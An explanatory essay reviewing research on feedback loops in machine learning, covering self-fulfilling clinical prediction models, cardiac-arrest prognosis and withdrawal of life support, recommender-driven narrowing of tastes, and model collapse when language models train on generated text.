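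In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks ranked patients by risk most accurately. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method whose coefficients people can read. The AUC here is the chance that a model gave a random patient who died a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

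The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. People with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor faster, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk.

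If a hospital had used this rule to decide admissions, it would have sent asthma patients home because earlier asthma patients had done well in intensive care. Testing the rule on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, since the asthma patients in those records had been in intensive care too.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they couldn't read the networks to check for similar problems with other patients, such as pregnant women, who might also get unusually aggressive care for pneumonia. They judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, whose asthma coefficient they could correct by hand, so the networks never harmed anyone.

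Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of the project's patients with a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so a readable model didn't have to be less accurate. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but can't work out the correct one for asthma from the records, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

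### Choosing patients for radiotherapy

Somebody noticed the asthma rule because it looked absurd. But a harmful model can look sensible, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can keep a good AUC after a hospital starts using it.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects and experts advise using less of it, so the hospital decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest. To identify them, it fits a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, and the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so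 the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy does not affect survival for those with slow-growing tumours.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
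| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.74 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |

To calculate the AUC, we pair every survivor with every patient who died. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 100 survivors and 100 deaths make 10,000 pairs. In 3,600 of them (60 × 60), the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,800 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumour, so the model tied them and each pair counts as half. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

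Under the new policy there are 75 survivors and 125 deaths, which make 9,375 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 5,100 pairs correctly and ties on 3,675. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 0.74. The hospital's main measure of the model has risen from 0.60, although 25 more patients have died. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, it would have halved its use of the treatment without any additional deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

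### When does a rise in AUC mean harm?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful to a group of patients if the group's outcomes are worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This technical definition includes some cases where patients benefit.

Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

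- Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- After deployment, it treats only patients whose prediction is above a cut-off, and this includes some patients but not all.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The setting is as simple as possible, with one yes-or-no feature (such as fast or slow growth), one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. By the theorem, some models in this setting are both harmful and self-fulfilling.

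Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose whom to treat, and treats only the patients it expects to do well. If the treatment doesn't reduce the chances of a good outcome for either those patients or the ones expected to do badly, the model's AUC can't fall. But if the hospital used to treat everyone, and the treatment was helping the patients who no longer get it, the model also harms those patients. This is true regardless of how accurate the model was on the old data.

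Van Amsterdam and colleagues also work out what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

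The table follows from changing only one group's treatment. A rise in AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, so the patients whose treatment changed must be doing worse if they already had the worse outlook, and better if they had the better one.

If a hospital uses a model to start treating high-risk patients, the model's AUC can rise only if the treatment hurts them. This kind of harm is less common, because regulators usually want trial evidence that a treatment helps on average. The more serious risk is withholding treatment from people with a poor outlook. Doctors do this when a treatment is scarce, as ventilators were in the pandemic, or when they expect it to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis. They don't report that the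 score has harmed anyone.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming unusually strong treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. But most hospitals use many features to decide which patients to treat, and the proofs don't cover that. The table also assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. It is best suited to checking whether a model that a hospital has already deployed did harm.

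### What calibration can show

A hospital could also check calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match what happens. In the radiotherapy example, this check would reveal a problem, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 15% do under the new policy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it did not affect the outcome. This is because the model predicts a single survival rate for each group. Calibration before deployment means that this prediction equals the group's survival rate under the old treatment policy, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the rate under the new policy, so the two rates must be equal.

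"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" concludes that a model that stays calibrated after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the model predicts only survival, and treatment decisions also affect other outcomes. If the hospital withdrew radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40% and the model would remain perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would avoid the side effects. The result also concerns a model that separates patients into only two groups. In a model with many features, a change in treatment could help some patients and harm others with the same score, and their average survival might not change.

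The calibration alarm helps only if the hospital interprets it correctly. Many hospitals would conclude that the model had become inaccurate and retrain it. The new model would predict 15% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is their survival rate when they go untreated. It would be performatively stable, and neither the AUC nor the calibration would show anything wrong from then on.

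*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and often causes complications, so the hospital in the example doesn't offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, and so do others like them. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out whether it could now save them, because none of them receive it. This example is also hypothetical, and the paper doesn't claim to have observed the loop in a hospital.

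### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good model can also look bad after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine one that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to develop very low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

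Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives a warning for 100 of 1,000 patients. Doctors treat those 100 and prevent three quarters of the cases that would otherwise have occurred among them.

| | No one acts on the warnings | Doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of low blood pressure among the 100 with a warning | 40 | 10 |
| Cases among the 900 without a warning | 20 | 20 |
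| Share of warnings that prove correct | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The model's warnings are the same and 30 patients have avoided a crisis, but an evaluator who looked only at its accuracy might recommend switching it off. If the treatment worked every time, the AUC would be 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The total number of cases, which falls from 60 to 30, would be a better guide, though other changes, such as in the patients or in other care, could also have reduced it.

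In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations. They took a published model that predicts from health records and altered the records as if doctors had responded to more of its warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The AUC fell sharply as doctors responded more often and more effectively, although the model hadn't changed. In another simulation, the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, which was enough to throw the apparent share of correct warnings off by about 65%.

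Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures by estimating how many patients would have fallen ill without the warnings. This requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works and no unrecorded differences between the patients who got it and those who didn't. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) similarly argues that when a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, its AUC and accuracy after deployment are biased unless the analyst adjusts for who received treatment.

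Retraining a model after its predictions have helped patients can also lead to harm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives the example of a population where nobody has had a flu vaccine and predictions of high risk lead to widespread vaccination. A new model fitted to the vaccinated population could rate the same people as low risk. If doctors then stopped vaccinating them, their risk would rise again.

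*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how a model's influence on care affects later models. The researchers set a model to detect 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly rated as low risk. After one round of retraining on data that the model had influenced, specificity fell by 9% to 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the model and how well their treatments worked. Specificity was also 8% to 15% lower when the researchers built the mortality model on data influenced by a different model, one for kidney injury. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when a model influenced a patient's care.

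These simulations show that the effect can be large, but nobody knows how large it is in a typical hospital. Low accuracy after deployment may also reflect a real fault in the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues discuss a 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, and note that such poor results can occur either because the model doesn't suit new hospitals or because doctors acted on its warnings in time.

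Van Amsterdam and colleagues think regulators have mostly asked for the wrong check. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both recommend monitoring medical AI after deployment, but their guidance focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that followed it too literally could keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the sepsis warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer hospitals to track treatments and patients' outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial of the deployment.

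### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best evidence from real hospitals concerns predictions that doctors make themselves, with the help of tests. After doctors restart a patient's heart, the patient may stay in a coma with brain damage. Doctors then estimate the chance of recovery. If it is very low, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient usually dies. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, according to *Burying our mistakes*.

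In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024), the philosopher Mayli Mertens defines "self-fulfilling prophecy" more broadly than the sociologist Merton did, to include predictions that were right from the start. Mertens counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling when somebody believes a prediction and acts on it, and the situation responds to that action in a way that makes the prediction come true. She distinguishes two kinds. A transformative prophecy changes the outcome, as when a patient who would have recovered dies because doctors withdrew life support. An operative prophecy changes only how the outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies sooner because doctors withdrew life support.

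Suppose that doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients with a poor prognosis, and that five of them would have recovered. All 100 die, so the prognosis has a perfect record. It was transformative for five patients and operative for 95, but nobody can tell which were which. Mertens argues that operative prophecies matter, even though they prevent no recoveries, because they make the doctors' record look like evidence that the prognosis was reliable. Once life support was withdrawn, the patients would have died whether it was reliable or not.

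Withdrawing life support can still be a reasonable decision, as *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* argues in the case of an imagined 62-year-old patient whose family agrees to it. The paper adds that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. King and Mertens argue that this failure to check and correct predictions connects self-fulfilling prophecies to feedback loops.

### How many of them could have recovered?

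Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often this happens. They studied 2,391 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because of the expected brain damage, and the other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, when doctors may have held back some treatments. The researchers showed each case to three or four experts from an international group of 38 and asked how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if treatment had continued.

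At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 64% of the cases, and all of the experts did in 16%. But 1% is a low threshold, and the typical estimate was below it. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 14% of cases, and all of them did in only 18 of the 1,431 cases.

The experts did well on a small test, giving at least a 25% chance of recovery to all 30 patients who had recovered. But nobody could check their estimates for the patients who died, and the experts had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support. The study therefore documents doubt about many of these deaths but can't establish that any particular patient would have lived.

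Researchers have also compared patients whose care ended early with similar patients whose care continued. A 2016 study, also led by Elmer, estimated that 26% of patients could have survived if doctors had waited, including 16% without serious brain damage, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. Such estimates will be too high if doctors tended to withdraw care from patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show.

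The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from patients who stayed on life support. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst.

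This let the researchers count how often the standard tests were wrong. In the first week, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well had no pupil or corneal reflexes, a standard sign of a poor prognosis. By the end of the second week, this was true of only 1 of 33. Of the 15 patients with at least two bad signs in the first week, one made a good recovery. Of the 16 with at least two in the second week, none did. Even if the true recovery rate were 10%, a group of 16 would contain no recoveries about 19% of the time. But studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors did not withdraw life support, also found no mistakes when two recommended tests agreed.

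Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support within four weeks. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly on continued treatment. For most of these 39, the prophecy was probably operative, meaning that it helped bring about a poor outcome that would have happened anyway. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also found no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis.

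The two main studies are compatible because they cover different periods. The German patients had all reached the third day, the earliest point at which guidelines recommend a prognosis, and the tests worked best in the second week. At the American centre, half of the withdrawals for expected brain damage happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. The risk of a transformative prophecy is probably small when several late tests agree and larger when doctors decide early or rely on one test.

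*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023) warns that machine learning could spread these errors more widely by systematically applying one hospital's past decisions to new patients. Anyone who fits a model to records like the American ones has to decide how to count the 1,431 uncertain deaths. The share of patients in the data who had a good outcome, or the potential for one, is 26% if all of those who died are counted as patients who could not have recovered, and 86% if they are all counted as patients who might have.

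## What happens when recommenders and language models learn from their own output?

A hospital that withdraws life support never finds out whether the patient would have recovered. A recommender has a milder form of the same problem, because it gets feedback mainly on the items it shows. Language models learn from text, some of which earlier models wrote.

### Clicks on what the recommender chose

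Suppose a site offers two films, and each viewer's liking for each film is a random number between 0 and 1, so neither film is better overall. Viewers also tend to pick whatever is at the top of the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this tendency by multiplying a user's liking for an item by its rank to the power −0.8. This leaves the top item's score unchanged and cuts the second item's to 57% of its original value. If each viewer picks the film with the higher score, the film listed first gets 71% of the views, and about one viewer in five watches the film they like less. A recommender that treats views as a measure of liking will then rate the top film higher and keep it at the top.

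The full simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes. Each of them chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. Chaney and colleagues compared four common ways of ranking items:

- by popularity
- by the items' attributes
- by what a user's friends chose
- by matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everybody's choices

They also included a random recommender and an ideal one with complete information about what every user would enjoy. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who have each watched 50 films, 25 of them the same, score 25/75, or one third.

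People with similar tastes should end up with similar films, so Chaney and colleagues compared how alike users' choices became under each system with how alike they became under the ideal recommender. When they trained each system once, halfway through 100 rounds, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems every round after the tenth, the choices kept growing more alike, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed them. The users a system served worst tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

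Rank has a lot of influence in the simulation. A user chooses the tenth item over the top one only if it appeals to them more than six times as much. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held with other formulas for rank, but a simulation can't show how strong the effect is among real viewers.

The loop also distorts the tests that engineers use to compare recommenders. They usually check whether a new system predicts choices in old records, but the old system influenced those choices, so the test favours systems like the old one. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues weighted the records to correct for what the recommender had shown, much as a police force can divide each district's crime count by its share of the patrols. The correction made users' choices less alike and increased their enjoyment.

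### When do interests drift to extremes?

Tastes can change too. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studied users whose interest in an item changes each time they see it. In its simulation, interest is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

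At μ = 0 the user clicks half the time, so the ups and downs balance. At μ = 1 the chance of a click is 73%, so interest rises by 0.46 of a step on average, and at μ = −1 it falls by as much. A chance move away from zero therefore tends to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a system keeps showing the item, interest will eventually go to one extreme or the other under fairly mild conditions. These are that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, once interest is far enough from the middle, the average step moves it further out by at least some fixed amount.

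If people instead tire of what they click on, their interest moves back towards the middle on average and can settle. Jiang and colleagues show that, in a simpler version of the model without chance, interest then approaches a fixed level whatever the recommender does. Their theorem doesn't establish which kind of user is more common.

The recommender affects how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues simulated recommenders that showed 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. All except a random one soon concentrated on the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure. A recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly caused faster drift than those that had to learn them by trial and error, so greater accuracy made the problem worse. Adding a little randomness to that recommender sped up the drift, because it sometimes turned up items whose appeal grew even faster, and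 it took larger amounts to slow the drift.

A steady supply of new items can stop the drift, because the system doesn't have to keep showing any one item forever. This worked for systems that explored new items, but not for one that always showed the user's current favourites.

Hardt's result that retraining can recover the relative merits of videos offers little protection here, because the recommender is changing those merits.

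### Do real platforms show these effects?

Studies of real services, several of which Jiang and colleagues review, give mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, both the recommended films and the ones people engaged with became less varied over time. The simulations show the same pattern, but people's interests might have narrowed without a recommender. In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic separated the effect of Facebook's algorithm from that of people's own choices, and found that the choices did more to create echo chambers.

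Flaxman, Goel and Rao found in 2016 that online services were associated with more political polarization but also with more exposure to the other side's views. Jiang and colleagues point out that these findings are compatible, since in their model interests can drift even when recommendations are random. Three other studies, all of online news, found evidence against echo chambers.

Studies have found narrowing on some real services, but they don't establish that retraining caused it. A platform could test this by giving some users a recommender retrained on clicks on its own recommendations, and others one that also corrects for which items it showed. The studies are also all from before 2019, and platforms have changed a lot since then, so they are weak evidence about today's feeds. Simulations show that retraining could plausibly cause narrowing, but the size of the effect on current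 platforms is uncertain.

### Ten numbers, again and again

A language model can train on its own output without any person responding to it. In an early case, Google's researchers worried that their translation system was learning from its own translations on the web, and began marking its output so they could recognise it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term "model collapse" for what can happen when models learn from earlier models' output over many generations. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output varies much less and hardly resembles the original data.

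It happens even with a normal distribution. Suppose a statistician draws 10 values from one with mean 0 and variance 1, and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The statistician then discards the values, draws 10 new ones from the fitted distribution, fits again and keeps going. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the 10 values from their own mean. Values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average nine tenths of the variance of the distribution they came from. After ten rounds, the expected variance is:

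0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Meanwhile, the fitted mean drifts away from the true mean of zero. After ten rounds, its expected squared distance from zero is 0.65, which equals the variance the model has lost. The final distribution is therefore too narrow and probably centred in the wrong place.

A typical run loses more variance than the average suggests, because a few runs keep a large variance and pull the average up. About half end with less than roughly 11% of the original variance. If the statistician corrects the estimate by dividing by 9 instead of 10, the expected variance stays at 1, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance itself still shrinks to zero in the long run. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and an increase of 50% followed by a decrease of 50%, for example, leaves only 75% of it.

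Larger samples slow the process. With 1,000 values per round, the expected variance after ten rounds is still 99% of its original value. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the number of rounds before the spread disappears grows roughly in proportion to the sample size.

They also worked out how long a word survives if each model learns only word frequencies and writes a new corpus of the same size. A word that occurs once in a large corpus has a 37% chance of not appearing in the next one. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero and no later model can bring it back. Their formula gives these chances of survival:

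| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 86% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts about ten times as long. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow in models that fit their data well, at least for fairly common words and phrases. But rare cases can matter out of proportion to their number, since they often concern marginalised groups, as Shumailov and colleagues note.

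### From church towers to jackrabbits

Real language models have further sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, or the training method may not find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect on OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta.

They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. The generated text became the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after it, and so on. They ran each experiment five times.

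The researchers measured performance on real Wikipedia text by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The original model scored 115, and fine-tuning on real articles reduced this to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, the paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", presumably meaning that perplexity rose by that much over the starting level. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance degraded only slightly.

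The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To test whether repetition was causing the collapse, the researchers penalised it. Perplexity roughly doubled, and the models were at least as prone to collapse as before.

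The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a real language model within a few generations. It is weaker evidence about how newer models will fare, because its main version discarded all the original text after the first round, which developers have no obvious reason to do.

### What if nobody throws the old data away?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the collections generated so far.

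When new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with the number of rounds for every size of model. When new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with ever larger collections of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data didn't fully explain the difference.

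A regression model shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose an analyst fits a line to a batch of real data that follows a linear relationship with noise, uses the line to generate a new batch with the same amount of noise, and fits again. Each batch adds its own random error. If each batch replaces the last, the second fit contains the errors of two batches, the third contains the errors of three, and so on. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the expected squared error after n fits is n times that of the first fit.

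Now suppose the analyst keeps everything. When batch i arrives, the pool already holds i − 1 batches, and fitting a line to them gives the current estimate. The new batch on its own would give the current estimate plus a new error eᵢ. Since it makes up only 1/i of the pool, the combined fit is:

new estimate = current estimate + eᵢ/i

Squaring turns the 1/i into 1/i², so the total error after n rounds is the first fit's error multiplied by:

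1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms we add. If the analyst discards the old data but generates larger batches each time, the terms are 1/i instead, and their sum grows slowly without limit.

| Rounds | Each batch replaces the last | Replacement with growing batches | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
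| No end | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The figures are multiples of the first fit's error, which is σ²d/(T − d − 1) for noise of variance σ², d inputs and T data points per batch.

The same thing happens with the ten numbers. If the statistician keeps every value and fits to the whole pool, the expected variance is 85% of the original after ten rounds instead of 35%, and it never falls below 84%.

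Although the error stays bounded, after 100 rounds the analyst has a worse estimate than at the start, despite having 100 times as much data. With 100 batches of real data, the error would have fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value. The bound is also guaranteed only for linear models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. They also cite earlier work by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation.

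### Copying the mix or picking the likeliest answer

Keeping old data limits random errors, but a model can also make the same error every round. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women who work in healthcare. Suppose two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that gives each picture the most likely label will call all of them nurses. If people post the labelled pictures online and the next model trains on them, its training data will overstate the share of nurses.

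A model could instead label a random two thirds of the pictures as nurses, which would preserve the original mix. It would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always answers "nurse". The more accurate model therefore skews the mix of labels in the next model's training data more.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that such a bias can grow to at most the bias added in one round divided by the human share of new data. Suppose a model's output always contains 2 percentage points more nurses than its training data, and people supply 20% of the new labels each round. If the training data contain b points too many nurses, the output contains b + 2 too many, and the new data contain 0.8 × (b + 2) too many. The bias stops growing when this equals b, at b = 8, so the output ends up with 10 points too many nurses. If people supplied half of the labels, it would end up with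 4 points too many.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. In one, half of the pictures showed dogs and the model's initial bias was small. After 90 rounds, with models supplying 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved because the dataset had grown. In another, the model described activities such as cooking, and bias was measured on activities where most of the people in the data were women. About 70% of the labels for these activities were female, but the first model predicted 90%, which rose to 97% after 16 rounds. It was still 95% when people supplied half of the new labels, so more human data helped little against such a large initial bias.

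For text, they compared two ways of generating sentences with GPT-2, an early language model. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the likely ones, while beam search looks for the most likely continuation as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a generated text, which they used as a sign of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise with beam search exceeded their theoretical limit, which they attribute to beam search not being guaranteed to reproduce the mix in the training data. Feedback can exaggerate an error in either direction. With beam search, toxic language became slightly less common because the first model already produced less of it than its training data contained.

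Shumailov and colleagues used beam search to generate their text, and that choice may have caused part of the collapse they saw. Beam search can't be the only cause, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at random and their models still got worse when generated stories replaced the old ones.

### How much fresh text is enough?

Hardt applied his theory of stable signals to language models, treating text from people as the signal. He assumed unlimited data, which removes the chance errors that make the variance shrink. Under this assumption, a model that trains only on its own output doesn't change, so it keeps whatever errors it started with.

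If some of the new text comes from people, the errors shrink. Suppose a model writes "nurse" 90% of the time in places where people would write it 67% of the time. If each new training set is 20% human text and 80% text from the latest model, the error shrinks by a fifth each round, from 23 percentage points to about 2.5 after ten rounds.

The human share of the training data can even fall over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. Hardt proves that, unless some training set is entirely human, the error disappears if and only if the shares add up to infinity. The error eventually vanishes if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

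Hardt's analysis also shows that errors shrink more slowly when developers keep all the data. Suppose the first training set is as large as each later addition, and each addition is again 20% human text. After ten rounds, 66% of the original error remains if developers keep everything, compared with 11% if they train only on each round's new mixture. Reducing the error to a tenth would take more than 100,000 rounds instead of 11, because the pool still contains text written by the early, less accurate models.

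Accumulation therefore protects against chance errors but preserves systematic ones. Developers would probably do best to keep all the human text and discard old generated text, if they could tell the two apart. But Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track generated text across the web, and expect text collected before language models became common to grow more valuable.

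Text on the web also comes from many different models, so a company that keeps its own model's output out of its training data could still train on a competitor's. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another.

### Models trained almost entirely on generated text

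Developers also generate training data on purpose, and the results can be good. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It includes questions, answers and written reasoning about each article.

The researchers trained three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their data: SYNTH, English Wikipedia itself, or educational documents collected from the web. The Wikipedia and web models couldn't give valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers trained them further on conversations and exam questions. Even then, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tasks and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. It did much worse than a leading model of similar size on tests of broad web knowledge, which 58,698 articles can't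 fully cover.

This is strong evidence that generated text need not harm a model, but it doesn't test repeated training. SYNTH is a single generation of text, written by larger models that had learned from far more text, so the smaller model learned from their knowledge as well as from Wikipedia. When the researchers prompted one large model with changing instructions, its questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings. To keep the data varied, they trained a separate model to write questions and chose the type, difficulty, style and language of each question at random.

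Automatic checking can add information too. For arithmetic, the SYNTH researchers took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers and had a program recalculate the answers, so the correct answers don't depend on the model's output. Gao and colleagues describe systems that go further, in which the current model helps generate and select its next training examples.

Checking a model's answers removes errors but doesn't restore what the model leaves out. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If the developers keep only correct answers, every remaining example is right, but hard problems now make up 10% of the data instead of 50%. Rare skills can disappear the way rare words do unless the developers correct the mix, for instance by generating more attempts at the hard problems.

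Repeated learning can also favour useful structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that generations of simple neural networks can settle on a well-organised dataset instead of degrading. Its theory doesn't yet cover the nonlinear networks people use in practice.

### What the model did not shape

Both loops depend on how much information enters from outside the model, but that information arrives in different ways.

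| Training data | What comes from outside | What the model still influences |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended items | People's responses to those items | Which items get a response, and possibly people's interests |
| The model's own text | Nothing | All of it |
| The model's text after an automatic check | Whether each answer is correct | Which kinds of problem survive the check |
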